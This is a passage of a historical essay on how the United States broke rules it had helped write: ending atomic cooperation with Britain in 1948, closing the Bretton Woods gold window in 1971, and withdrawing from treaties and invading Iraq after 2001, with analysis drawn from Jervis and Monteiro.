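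Churchill later claimed that McMahon had told him there would have been no such Act if Congress had known of the Quebec Agreement. That is possible, but the two senators' reaction suggests that earlier disclosure might only have made the attack on the British veto come sooner.

American and Canadian mines could not supply enough uranium ore to keep the American plants running. An interim deal in July 1946 had divided new supplies equally between the United States and Britain, but Britain had no large plants yet, so its half piled up unused. By late 1947 Britain had about 3,200 tons in stock, while the American programme required 2,547 tons a year. Hewlett and Duncan report that without the British stocks and the British share of Congo production, the American plants could have run at only a fraction of their capacity. Britain also had influence in Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines,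 and in South Africa, the most promising future source.

### The bargain of January 1948

Senior officials considered using Marshall Plan aid for rebuilding western Europe as leverage to obtain the ore. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947) show that they decided against it. George Kennan, the department's head of policy planning, warned that the United States would face severe criticism if anyone found out. But Vandenberg said in November that he would raise the matter again if the British were stubborn. Britain badly needed dollars, and its negotiators probably understood the risk to their aid without an explicit threat.

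At the same meeting, Secretary of the Navy James Forrestal asked whether Roosevelt's promise about the bomb still bound the United States. Edmund Gullion of the State Department replied that the United States admitted the agreements were valid but had never decided whether they still applied in peacetime.

Britain was more willing to give up the consent clause than its stockpile of ore. Makins had told Acheson early in 1947 that he saw no objection to dropping the clause as part of a larger settlement. But according to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State* (Lovett, 1948), the British delegates arrived with orders from their cabinet not to ship "a single pound" of the stockpile. Robert Lovett, who had succeeded Acheson and led the American side, argued that no Western country would be secure if a shortage held back American bomb production. The British went home midway through the talks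 and returned willing to release the ore.

On 7 January 1948 the Combined Policy Committee recorded the result as a *modus vivendi*, a provisional arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval. Its text, printed in *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I*, cancelled all earlier atomic agreements among the United States, Britain and Canada, including the Quebec Agreement, with a few exceptions.

| Matter | Earlier terms | Terms from January 1948 |
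|---|---|---|
| Use of the bomb against third parties | Each country needs the other's consent | No consent needed |
| Information | Full exchange on research, case by case on large plants | Agreed subjects only, as far as national laws allow |
| Congo ore | Half each, from July 1946 | All to the United States in 1948 and 1949 |
| British ore stocks | About 3,200 tons, under British control | Surplus available to meet American needs |
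| British commercial use | American president sets the terms | No such limit |

Vandenberg told Lovett he was relieved. Lovett assured Congress that the exchange of information was "heavily loaded in our favor". Britain gained too, since the American president no longer controlled its commercial use of atomic energy. The right of consent had been mutual, so the United States also gave up its veto over the use of any bomb that Britain might build later.

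### How far the lead explains the break

The break began before the McMahon Act. Truman had issued his order a year earlier, and by April 1946 American negotiators were already refusing to give Britain the information it wanted. In 1947 Gullion told the secretaries that the exchange had stopped largely "on our decision".

American officials also interpreted the law more loosely when they wanted ore. In November 1947 the Commission's general counsel, Herbert Marks, argued that the Act permitted exchanges that served the "common defense and security". Officials accepted a limited version of the cooperation that the commissioners had called illegal in January.

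Fear of spies also mattered, though it too came after Truman's order. In September 1945 a Soviet cipher clerk defected in Canada, and his evidence led British police to arrest the physicist Alan Nunn May in March 1946, while Congress was debating the Act. The case strengthened those who wanted strict secrecy. American officials did not yet know about two more damaging Soviet agents, Klaus Fuchs and Donald Maclean, so their spying cannot explain what those officials did in 1948. Hewlett and Duncan place Fuchs, a British scientist who was passing atomic secrets to Moscow, at a conference on secrecy rules in Washington in November 1947. Maclean was one of the British secretaries to the committee that approved the *modus vivendi*. The exposure of Fuchs in 1950 and Maclean's flight to Moscow in 1951 made it harder to restore cooperation.

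The American lead best explains which parts of the partnership survived. Washington stopped sharing information once Britain stood to learn more than it could contribute, but it kept the joint arrangements for buying ore, which it still needed. Attlee had complained to Truman about this imbalance in 1946. The United States had already stopped honoring much of the agreement, and it negotiated a formal end mainly because it had poor alternatives for getting uranium without Britain. If Britain had held no ore, Washington would probably have had little reason to offer it anything.

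The American lead only partly explains the hostility to the consent clause. The senators also objected to any foreign veto over the country's most powerful weapon, even one held by a friendly government. Britain had never used its veto, and the Joint Chiefs expected it to be an ally in any future war.

### The Baruch Plan

During the same years the United States offered to give up all its bombs. In March 1946 a committee under Acheson completed the State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which proposed an Atomic Development Authority to run the dangerous parts of atomic work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June, according to the government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*. Under this plan, an international authority would manage uranium mines, refineries and reactors, and inspect for hidden ones.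 Baruch added a provision that no government could veto the authority's operations or the punishment of violators.

The United States would transfer control in stages and destroy its weapons at the end. In December 1945, senators had told Secretary of State James Byrnes that working in stages would release too much information before there were real safeguards, according to Time's *International Safety in a Package*. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first and then agree on controls.

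Neither side could safely go first. If the United States destroyed its bombs, it would have only a Soviet promise to accept inspection. If the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors, it would reveal its mines and factories while the United States still had the only bombs and could halt the process. Weaker states face this commitment problem with any leading state, and the American monopoly on the bomb made it worse.

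Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called the plan a scheme to preserve the American monopoly and said such inspection would interfere intolerably in domestic affairs. He had a practical reason to demand a veto. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission had voted for its first report, which followed the American approach, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose votes in the new authority as well. In June 1947 he offered international inspection of plants that would remain in national hands, subject to a veto. An Australian delegate thought the proposals vague and said they might have been useful a year earlier.

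The Soviet Union also had a reason to delay, since it was building its own bomb. Kennan concluded in August 1947 that time favoured Moscow. By then senior Americans had doubts too. When Forrestal asked what would happen if the Soviets suddenly accepted the American proposal, Secretary of State George Marshall replied that the United States would have to honour its offer, but would re-examine the whole international situation before agreeing to a timetable. The United States had made a serious offer to bind itself, but the proposal let it control much of the timing. The UN commission reported an impasse in May 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

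### Proposals to use the monopoly

Some people wanted the United States to force a settlement while it alone had the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that a realistic country would not let any state it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy that state's capacity to make them. In the later 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, said in October 1948 that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it made its demands before the Soviets had the bomb. Russell and Churchill hoped a threat would be enough, and all three men thought the West's position would only get worse.

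Their argument depended on the monopoly being a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose America's will on all rivals, but the actual advantage was much smaller. The United States had about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and around fifty a year later, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* reproduces a memorandum from late 1948 in which the Joint Chiefs warned that American commitments were "very greatly in excess" of the country's ability to meet them. They were not discussing preventive war, but a military that could not meet its existing commitments was hardly ready to start one. They added that America's potential power had not stopped Soviet pressure, which suggests that threats might have failed too.

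NSC 68, an American policy paper from April 1950, considered preventive war directly. It predicted that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would leave Soviet forces able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested that the country might start a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech, and Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. It is hard to say how much the moral objection would have mattered if officials had expected an easy victory. In Powell's terms, the United States had a good chance of winning but would have lost too much by fighting.

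### Britain's own bomb and the agreement of 1958

After losing American help, Britain redid the work itself. A small group of ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, a year before the *modus vivendi*, and Britain tested one in October 1952. The test did not restore the partnership, and the following month the United States tested a hydrogen device, which put Britain years behind again.

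British ministers approved work on a hydrogen bomb in July 1954. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which shook Americans' confidence in their technical lead. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the next month. In 1958 Congress amended the atomic energy law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain qualified, and on 3 July the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called "the Great Prize".

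The new agreement covered nuclear materials, technology and information, but it did not restore the right of consent. The nearest replacement was a much narrower promise Truman had made to Churchill in January 1952, that the two governments would decide jointly on the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency.

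## The United States breaks the Bretton Woods monetary rules, 1971

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed on rules for exchange rates that American officials had done the most to write. On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop selling gold to foreign governments at a fixed price, which had been its main duty under those rules. The United States' lead had been growing when it dropped its atomic promises to Britain, but by 1971 it had been losing gold for more than a decade, and western Europe and Japan had recovered from the war and were competing with American industry. It still had by far the largest economy in the system, and it defended most of the governments that held dollars.

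### Gold at 35 dollars an ounce

Each member of the new International Monetary Fund (IMF) declared a fixed value for its currency and agreed to keep the market rate within 1 percent of it. In practice, members pegged their currencies to the dollar. When the franc weakened, for example, the French central bank bought francs with dollars from its reserves, and when the franc rose, it sold francs and added the dollars to its reserves. A member could change its currency's declared value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", and it had to consult the Fund first.

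The US Treasury, by contrast, exchanged dollars for gold whenever a foreign government or central bank asked, at 35 dollars an ounce, the price President Roosevelt had set in 1934. Officials called this the gold window, and private holders of dollars could not use it.

Because other countries needed dollars as reserves, Americans could pay for imports, foreign investments and troops abroad partly in dollars that foreigners then kept. In the 1960s Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French finance minister, called this an "exorbitant privilege". *Global Imbalances and the Lessons of Bretton Woods* (Eichengreen 2004) applies the phrase to the country at the core of the system then and later. The gold window limited the privilege, because a government that thought it held too many dollars could ask for gold instead. The United States also found it hard to change its exchange rate, since every other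 currency was pegged to the dollar.

American negotiators had created another difficulty for their successors during the wartime talks. John Maynard Keynes, for Britain, proposed a scheme to put pressure on countries with large trade surpluses as well as those with deficits. The Americans expected to have the largest surplus and refused. Under the rules they preferred, a deficit country eventually ran out of reserves and had to act, while a surplus country could go on accumulating them. By 1972 the United States had a deficit, and Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained to Henry Kissinger that the world treated a deficit as "an international sin" and a surplus as a virtue. He wanted rules that obliged surplus countries to adjust too, much as Keynes had.

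### The Triffin dilemma

The economist Robert Triffin explained in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1960) why the system would become unstable. As world trade grew, countries needed larger reserves, and gold mines could not supply enough at 35 dollars an ounce. The rest had to be dollars, which the United States supplied by paying out more abroad than it took in. But each year of deficits added to the dollars foreigners could try to exchange for gold, while the American gold stock stayed the same or shrank. Eventually holders would doubt that the Treasury could pay and hurry to exchange their dollars before others did. If the United States ended its deficits to prevent this, the world would run short of reserves. Economists call this choice between continuing and ending the deficits the Triffin dilemma.

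The figures moved as Triffin feared. These are rounded and in billions of dollars:

| End of year | US gold reserves | Dollar claims of foreign governments and central banks | All short-term dollar claims of foreigners | Gold as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 18 | 11 | 21 | About 85 percent |
| 1971 | 10 | 51 | 68 | About 15 percent |

In 1960 the Treasury could have exchanged gold for all the dollars foreign governments held and still had 7 billion dollars' worth left. At the end of 1971 it had enough gold for about a fifth of their dollars. Central banks bought some of those dollars after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in August, but the gold would not have covered their earlier holdings either. Private holdings also mattered, because a company worried about the dollar could sell its dollars to a central bank, which could then ask for gold.

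Some economists disputed that this had to end badly. Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant argued in 1966 that the United States was acting as a bank for the world, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. The comparison is fair, but a bank depends on its depositors' confidence, and American officials were working hard to preserve it. *Bretton Woods and the U.S. Decision to Intervene in the Foreign-Exchange Market* (Bordo, Humpage and Schwartz, 2006) describes how a worsening balance of payments and faster gold losses after 1957 led those officials to begin trading in the currency markets.

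The United States also pressured the countries that held dollars, most of them military allies. It threatened to withdraw troops if countries such as West Germany did not help with its payments problem, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Gold, Dollars, and Power*, a review of a book by the historian Francis Gavin. West Germany kept its dollars to the end, while France under Charles de Gaulle left NATO's integrated military command and converted its dollars into gold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Geoeconomics* attributes this difference to France's wish for more political independence.

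In January 1969 a task force told incoming President Nixon that the dollar had already become inconvertible in practice. The United States still sold some gold, but other governments understood that large requests were unwelcome and might end the sales altogether. The United States was therefore only partly honoring its commitment to exchange dollars for gold before Nixon abandoned it in 1971.

Triffin's argument explains why the promise became harder to keep, but not why it failed in 1971. The immediate problem was an outflow of short-term money. Coombs (1971) reported in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* that the official American payments balance went from a $2.7 billion surplus in 1969 to a $10.7 billion deficit in 1970, mainly because American interest rates fell faster than European ones and investors moved their money to Europe. Raising American rates could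 have brought some of it back, but risked raising unemployment. Nixon blamed tight money for his narrow defeat in the 1960 election and faced another election in 1972.

### The meeting at Camp David

The Treasury had a plan months before the United States broke the rules. On 8 May 1971, during a rush out of dollars and into German marks, it prepared a paper entitled "Contingency". According to the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary*, the paper proposed using the crisis to permanently improve the American balance of payments, make allies pay more for defence and reform the monetary system. It listed three means: suspending gold sales, restricting trade and reducing American forces in Europe and Japan.

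The drain resumed in August. Treasury Secretary John Connally cut short his holiday on the 12th and told the White House there was no panic, but "we're losing the initiative", according to the diary entry in the Nixon Library's *August 12, 1971*. Nixon took his economic advisers to Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland, the next afternoon. Nobody from the State Department or the National Security Council attended.

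Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recorded the discussion in detail, mostly in paraphrase (Haldeman, 1971, *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*). Connally wanted to close the gold window, let the dollar float at a rate set by markets, and impose an import tax of 10 to 15 percent. Burns opposed closing the window. He argued that a wage and price freeze, spending cuts and the import tax would "electrify the world" and be enough to stop the flight from the dollar. Paul Volcker, the Treasury's under secretary for monetary affairs, could then negotiate new exchange rates while the United States kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold. If a run on the dollar began anyway, Burns said, Nixon could close the window the next day.

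Connally replied that foreign central banks might not attack the dollar but would "nibble us to death". When Burns objected that the United States would be acting alone and against other countries' interests, Connally asked why they should keep worrying about other countries. Connally apparently also said, "We're broke. Anyone can topple us."

When the Americans discussed the import tax, Paul McCracken, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out that it would work against the float. The float was supposed to lower the dollar's value, but a tax that reduced imports would support it by reducing the supply of dollars abroad. Connally admitted this but still wanted the tax. Volcker would have kept it in reserve as a threat. Burns wanted to limit it to about six months so that other countries would not take it as aggression, but Connally refused to set a deadline. Nixon said the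 purpose was to prepare for negotiation, and he wanted any leverage he could get over Japan, with which he was quarrelling about textiles.

Domestic politics affected almost every argument. Nixon thought the public would like the freeze and the tax but fear closing the gold window, because people did not understand it. Herbert Stein, another economic adviser, thought unions would accept a wage freeze more readily in an international crisis. After the meeting, Nixon told Haldeman he leaned towards Burns's view and that someone would have to persuade Connally.

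By half past four the next morning, Nixon had nearly changed his mind. The diary entry in the Nixon Library's *August 14, 1971* records him saying that they must protect the dollar until they could negotiate "a new sound basis", and that they were only doing in August what they would have done in January. That remark fits the Treasury's May paper and suggests that the gold losses influenced the date more than the policy, though he was also justifying a decision he had doubted the night before.

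Nixon announced the programme on Sunday 15 August. He suspended the conversion of dollars into gold, placed a 10 percent surcharge on dutiable imports, froze wages and prices for 90 days and cut foreign aid by a tenth. He called the gold suspension temporary. His proclamation on the surcharge also declared a national emergency. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* explains that this seemed to prepare the way for using the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that gave the president wide power over trade. Burns defended the whole package at a staff briefing that afternoon.

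### What the United States obtained

Most currency markets stayed closed for a week. Japan tried to hold its old rate for almost two weeks, buying billions of dollars that it could no longer exchange for gold. The surcharge raised some duties above the limits the United States had accepted in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty. It let a country in payments trouble restrict the quantity of its imports, but not impose a surcharge. GATT members set up a working party to examine the measure in September (GATT 1971).

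The administration had not settled its international aims when Nixon spoke. Two days later, a Federal Reserve official told Burns in a memorandum that these aims had "not yet been explicitly spelled out" (Bryant (1971), in *Checklist of Issues to be Resolved in Coming Weeks*). By 10 September, the Treasury had a target of improving the American balance on goods and services by at least $13 billion. Because one country's surplus is another's deficit, other countries' combined balance would have had to worsen by the same amount. Other governments called the target too ambitious.

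Nixon and the French president, Georges Pompidou, agreed on a compromise in the Azores on 13 and 14 December. Finance ministers from ten leading economies completed it a few days later at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington.

| Matter | American position in autumn 1971 | Smithsonian Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gold sales to governments | No return to convertibility | Not resumed |
| Official gold price | No change from 35 dollars | 38 dollars |
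| Exchange rates | Dollar cheaper against other currencies, above all the yen | New fixed rates, with the yen up about 17 percent and the mark about 14 percent |
| Permitted movement around fixed rates | Wider than 1 percent | 2.25 percent either way |
| Balance on goods and services | Improvement of 13 billion dollars | No promised amount |
| Import surcharge | To be traded for concessions | Removed |

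The higher gold price mattered to France as an admission that the dollar had lost value, but it had little practical effect because the Treasury would not sell gold at 38 dollars an ounce either. Before August, a central bank with a billion dollars could claim 28.6 million ounces of gold. At the new price, the same dollars were nominally worth 26.3 million ounces, but the bank could not exchange them for any gold. Nixon also got a promise from Japan in October to limit its textile exports.

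The new rates lasted little more than a year. Britain could not hold its rate and let the pound float in June 1972. George Shultz, who had replaced Connally that month, thought floating was the right policy but warned Nixon against appearing too passive about the agreement. Speculators sold dollars heavily in January and February 1973. The Senate Finance Committee's *The International Monetary Crisis* (1973) gives the American payments deficit for the first quarter as $10.2 billion. The United States devalued the dollar again in February, to $42.22 an ounce of gold. Japan let the yen float within days, and in March the main European countries also stopped defending fixed rates against the dollar.

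IMF members then amended the Fund's Articles to fit the new practice, agreeing on the changes in 1976 and bringing them into force in 1978. The amendment abolished the official gold price and let each member choose its own exchange arrangement, except a peg to gold. Members also promised not to manipulate their exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, and the Fund was to monitor their compliance. A return to a general system of fixed but adjustable rates would need 85 percent of the votes. The United States remained a member with about a fifth of the votes, so it could block the restoration of the rules it had broken.

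### Decline or leverage

One can see this as the conduct of a leader in relative decline, giving up a commitment it could no longer keep. The United States was losing gold and facing real competition from allies it had helped to recover, whose recovery made the existing exchange rates increasingly unsuitable for American exporters. Staying in the system had also become more restrictive, because keeping the gold promise might have required higher interest rates shortly before an election. Nobody can say whether Burns's alternative would have worked, because Nixon never tried it.

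Decline alone would not have produced the import surcharge or the 13-billion-dollar target. A debtor that has run out of reserves usually has to accept its creditors' conditions, but the United States was able to impose conditions on its creditors. A central bank that held dollars could keep them and bear the loss if they fell, or sell them and push up its own currency, which hurt its country's exporters. The creditors' governments also depended on American markets, and most depended on American troops. Connally is said to have told European officials that the dollar was "our currency, but your problem". Their dependence on the United States reduced the retaliation it could expect for breaking the rule.

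This second reading is close to that of *System Maker and Privilege Taker* (Mastanduno 2009), which argues that the United States has consistently played both roles. It provides benefits to other countries, such as an open market and an international currency, and it exploits its position for its own gain. As Ikenberry and colleagues summarize it, such a state tries to make others bear the burden of adjustment, meaning the unpopular changes in prices, spending and exchange rates that correct an imbalance. Mastanduno adds that it can do this only if its partners are willing to collaborate. During the Cold War they mostly were, because they needed protection from the Soviet Union, and the United States won most of the struggles over adjustment. Afterwards it had less security leverage, and its partners had more economic alternatives.

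The two readings explain different parts of what happened. The shortage of gold explains why Washington closed the gold window, and American leverage explains the terms it then demanded. That leverage had limits, since Connally had to give way on the gold price and did not get the 13 billion dollars he wanted. Even so, his methods impressed later observers. Bergsten, who met Connally at the Treasury three days after Nixon's speech, asked in *The Reincarnation of John Connolly* whether Donald Trump's shocks to the world economy could have an effect similar to Connally's. He wrote this before the tariffs of 2025–26.

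Britain had much less leverage when it left the gold standard in 1931 than the United States had in 1971. It had run the pre-1914 gold standard and returned to gold in 1925 at the old rate of 4.86 dollars to the pound. When banking crises in Austria and Germany spread to London in the summer of 1931, Britain borrowed from New York and Paris and cut public spending to reassure lenders. It suspended gold payments on 21 September, only after the loans had run out, and the pound lost about 30 percent of its value by December. In early 1932 Britain also abandoned free trade by imposing a general tariff of 10 percent, and at Ottawa that summer it agreed on lower duties within the empire. The United States in 1971 still had 10 billion dollars in gold and sought no rescue, and it removed its surcharge after four months, once it had obtained concessions. Other countries still depended on Britain in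 1931, and many that traded with it and kept reserves in London pegged their currencies to the falling pound.

### Why the dollar stayed central

At Camp David, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, John Ehrlichman, worried that the dollar would no longer be the currency against which others were measured. Nixon answered that it still could be. He was right, even though the Treasury's promise to sell gold for dollars had seemed to be the reason for holding them.

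Palley (2022) argues in *Theorizing dollar hegemony, Part 1* that the dollar's position rests on American economic, military and political power, which works through markets. He divides dollar dominance into two eras, one under Bretton Woods until 1971 and another starting around 1980. On this view, gold was one of several supports for the dollar, and the others remained after the link to gold ended.

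Companies and governments also had practical reasons to keep using the dollar. Companies already priced oil and much other trade in dollars, and each had reason to continue as long as its customers and suppliers did. A central bank could buy or sell large amounts of US government debt quickly without moving the price much. No other country offered a market of that size, and West Germany and Japan discouraged foreigners from using their currencies as reserves because heavy demand would have pushed up their exchange rates. Floating was also less of a break than it appeared, because many governments kept buying dollars to prevent their own currencies from rising.

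The United States therefore kept most of the privilege after dropping the limit. Its partners began to build a substitute, but slowly. Members of the European Community tried to limit exchange-rate movements between their currencies from 1972, set up the European Monetary System in 1979 and introduced the euro in 1999. Twenty-five years later, the euro made up about a fifth of the world's currency reserves, while the dollar still made up more than half.

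## The United States after 2001: preventive war and exemption from international law

Thirty years after Nixon closed the gold window, the Soviet Union was gone and no other state came close to American power. In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) called the United States a "revisionist hegemon" and asked why it had not left the rules alone. He wrote that no country had a greater stake in the existing order or more power to preserve it, yet the United States was behaving more like a revolutionary state than a conservative one.

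### Three treaties and a war

In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty in which industrial countries agreed to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty that set no limits for developing countries.

In December 2001 Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In the 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit their defences against long-range missiles, reasoning that neither would attack if it could not block the other's retaliation. Bush said the treaty now hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue states". The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, invoked a clause that let a party leave after six months if "extraordinary events" had endangered its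 supreme interests. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002 (Bush 2002, *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

Bush also rejected the International Criminal Court. Governments had agreed in Rome in 1998 to set up the court to try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. President Clinton signed the treaty on 31 December 2000, weeks before leaving office. He wanted to influence how the court developed, but he saw "significant flaws" in it and said he would not recommend sending the treaty to the Senate until they were fixed (Bradley, *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty*, 2002). On 6 May 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, wrote to the United Nations that the United States did not intend to join and had no legal obligations from its signature (State Department, *International Criminal Court*,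 2002).

Bradley thought the letter was lawful because a state that signs a treaty must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose only until it makes clear that it will not join, and Bolton had made that clear.

The invasion of Iraq was a more serious break. From June 2002 Bush argued that the United States could not wait for threats to develop fully. He called this preemption, which normally means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Striking a state because it may become dangerous years later is preventive war. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". *The Curious Case of American Hegemony* (Hendrickson, 2005) reports that Washington could probably count on only 4 of the 15 votes in the Security Council. The United States invaded in March 2003 without the Council's authorisation, overthrew Saddam Hussein in three weeks and found no weapons of mass destruction.

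### Jervis's causes

Jervis first pointed to the lack of a rival. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union took up most of Washington's attention and could oppose American moves elsewhere. Without it, American leaders could turn to remaking other countries. The Soviet collapse also seemed to show that only democracy worked. Since almost every government at least claimed to respect democracy, American leaders could easily believe the time had come to spread it.

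The same position made the world look more dangerous. A state with interests everywhere can find a threat in any distant disturbance. Jervis compared the United States with Rome, which never established stable frontiers, and with Britain, whose trading posts in Africa and Asia drew it inland to deal with local disorder. The American frontier was ideological, because the Bush administration believed that undemocratic states would always threaten the United States. Allies also knew that Washington would not ignore problems, so they could leave it to deal with them.

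Jervis acknowledged that a hegemon should generally like international law, which slows change and makes it easier to get others to comply. But law applies the same rules to every state, while the hegemon claims a role that no other state performs. Its soldiers undertake the hardest operations, so they would be the most exposed to prosecution, and many governments would have reason to embarrass it. Jervis doubted that a state with such a role could live by any rules written in advance.

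Jervis gave the terrorist attacks of September 2001 less weight than most people did in explaining the new policy. The attacks greatly increased Bush's sense of threat, but Jervis thought the response was out of proportion to the danger. Fewer people had died in them than died on American roads in a month, and most dictatorships avoided terrorism because terrorists are hard to control. He thought two other causes helped explain why Americans still concluded that the world had to change. The first was Bush's religious conversion, which had taught him to believe in sudden transformations, and he took up the new policy within days. The second was American political culture, which Jervis considered because Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported similar policies despite their very different personalities. He argued that Americans tend to assume that other peoples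 want the American system and will adopt it once somebody removes the dictator.

Jervis listed six causes without saying which were necessary, so his explanation can fit almost any outcome. The order of events helps distinguish them. Before September 2001, Bush had already rejected Kyoto and was planning to move beyond the ABM Treaty, and Clinton had shared some of his doubts about the International Criminal Court. Preventive war and the campaign for democracy came after the attacks. The American lead in power can explain a long-standing dislike of limits, but not, by itself, why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 rather than in 1998. Kyoto fits Jervis's account least well because the main American objections were the cost to industry and the lack of limits for China and India, which had little to do with policing the world.

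### The Pentagon draft of 1992

Jervis contrasted Bush's policy with the Pentagon's draft Defense Planning Guidance of February 1992, whose first objective was to prevent a new rival on the scale of the Soviet Union from emerging. According to the excerpts in MERIP's *One World, No Rivals* (1992), Washington would do this partly by keeping its military lead and partly by considering other industrial nations' interests enough to discourage them from challenging its leadership. In effect, the draft offered them a weak form of self-binding. Jervis considered the draft's position the standard conservative one, because it aimed to preserve a system that suited the United States. He found little in it about preventive war or about democracy as a condition of peace.

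The contrast is weaker than he suggested. The National Security Archive's *Prevent the Reemergence of a New Rival* (2008), a collection of declassified drafts, shows that officials wanted the United States to be ready to act alone when collective action failed. In March 1992 they also raised the prospect of missile defences that the ABM Treaty would not have allowed. One draft mentions "disarming capabilities to destroy" just before a censored passage, so the drafters may have discussed preventive attacks, although the word "preempt" does not appear in the released text. *Choosing Primacy* (2018) describes the draft as a blueprint for maintaining and extending American supremacy within an open and democratic order.

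Many of the same people worked on both policies. Cheney was defence secretary in 1992, and Paul Wolfowitz and Lewis Libby, who oversaw the drafting, held senior posts again after 2001. Zalmay Khalilzad, whose office wrote the draft, recalls in The National Interest's *Was the Iraq War Conceived in a Secret 1992 Document?* that Cheney praised it as "a new rationale for our role in the world". After the draft leaked to the press, Senator Joe Biden attacked its "Pax Americana" thinking. Libby's team then replaced "rival" with "hostile power" but kept most of the ideas.

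These officials had wanted American supremacy for a decade without invading a country to change its government. The attacks of 2001 therefore mattered more than Jervis allowed, because they gave officials a reason to run risks they had previously avoided and made the public willing to support them.

### Why a state without rivals goes to war

Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, argued that in a unipolar world, one with a single great power, the leader would often fight weak states. This explanation does not rely on Bush's religion or American ideals. Many scholars had expected a unipolar world to be peaceful because nobody could challenge the leader, and Monteiro agreed that great powers could not fight each other in it.

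In a unipolar world, a weak state in a quarrel with the leading state has no other great power to turn to for protection. It cannot be sure that the leader will leave it alone, so it has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. Because a nuclear-armed state is very hard to coerce or overthrow, the leader wants to stop it and may attack before the weapons are ready. This can happen even if the leader only wants to preserve the existing distribution of power and alliances, a policy Monteiro called defensive dominance. The weak state has more to fear if the leader tries to change them in its own favour, which he called offensive dominance. He classified American policy in the Middle East as offensive from late 2001 to 2005.

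A simple calculation, which is not Monteiro's own, shows why the missing protector matters. Let C be what the leader expects a war to cost, D the damage it would suffer if a hostile state got nuclear weapons, and s its estimate of the chance that this will happen. If war would certainly remove the danger, it pays when

s × D > C.

With D at 100 and C at 20, the leader attacks if it puts the chance above 20 percent. If a great power protected the target, C might rise to 80, and the leader would need to be more than 80 percent sure. An attack at home could lower the threshold. If it convinced the leader that the damage would be 200, and C were still 20, the leader would need to be only just over 10 percent sure. But if the war really cost 60, the leader should have waited until it was 30 percent sure. A government that expects a war to cost little will therefore fight on weak evidence, and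 the Bush administration badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq.

Monteiro supported his theory with figures on how often great powers fought wars between states. He counted in "great-power years", so two great powers in one year count as two. The table divides his unipolar period at 2001, using his dates for the four American wars in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

| Period | Great-power years | Years at war | Share at war |
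|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945, several great powers | 791 | 143 | 18 percent |
| 1946–1989, two great powers | 88 | 14 | 16 percent |
| 1990–2011, one great power | 22 | 13 | 59 percent |
| Of which 1990–2000 | 11 | 2 | 18 percent |
| Of which 2001–2011 | 11 | 11 | 100 percent |

The 59 percent total is weaker evidence that unipolarity causes war than it appears. In the first eleven years of unipolarity, the United States was at war no more often than the great powers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The increase came entirely after September 2001, from two long occupations. Monteiro himself said that the period was too short for a systematic test.

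In a debate on Monteiro's later book (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3*), Michael Beckley raised a different objection. He pointed out that every country that had sought nuclear weapons began before the Cold War ended, and that both superpowers often fought weak states during it. He argued that a leading state without a rival should care less about weak states, because their quarrels no longer affect a larger contest. Monteiro replied that the problem was old but grew worse when weak states had no protector, because they gained more from a bomb and the leading state risked less by attacking them. He attributed the timing of the Iraq war to the attacks of 2001, which had made Washington less willing to tolerate uncertainty about Saddam's weapons.

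Saddam's calculations fit Monteiro's theory fairly well. He apparently hoped that France or Russia would prevent the invasion, or that American casualties would end it. France, Russia and China opposed authorising the war, but did little to stop it once Washington had shown it would go ahead.

### Exemption or new rules for everyone

A state that wants to change a rule for everyone has to accept that others will use the new rule. The Bush administration did not accept that other states could wage preventive war. If any state could invade a neighbour it expected to become dangerous, India and Pakistan could each have claimed the right to attack the other. Jervis thought the administration's refusal made sense from its own point of view, because if the hegemon dealt with threats early, other states would not need to.

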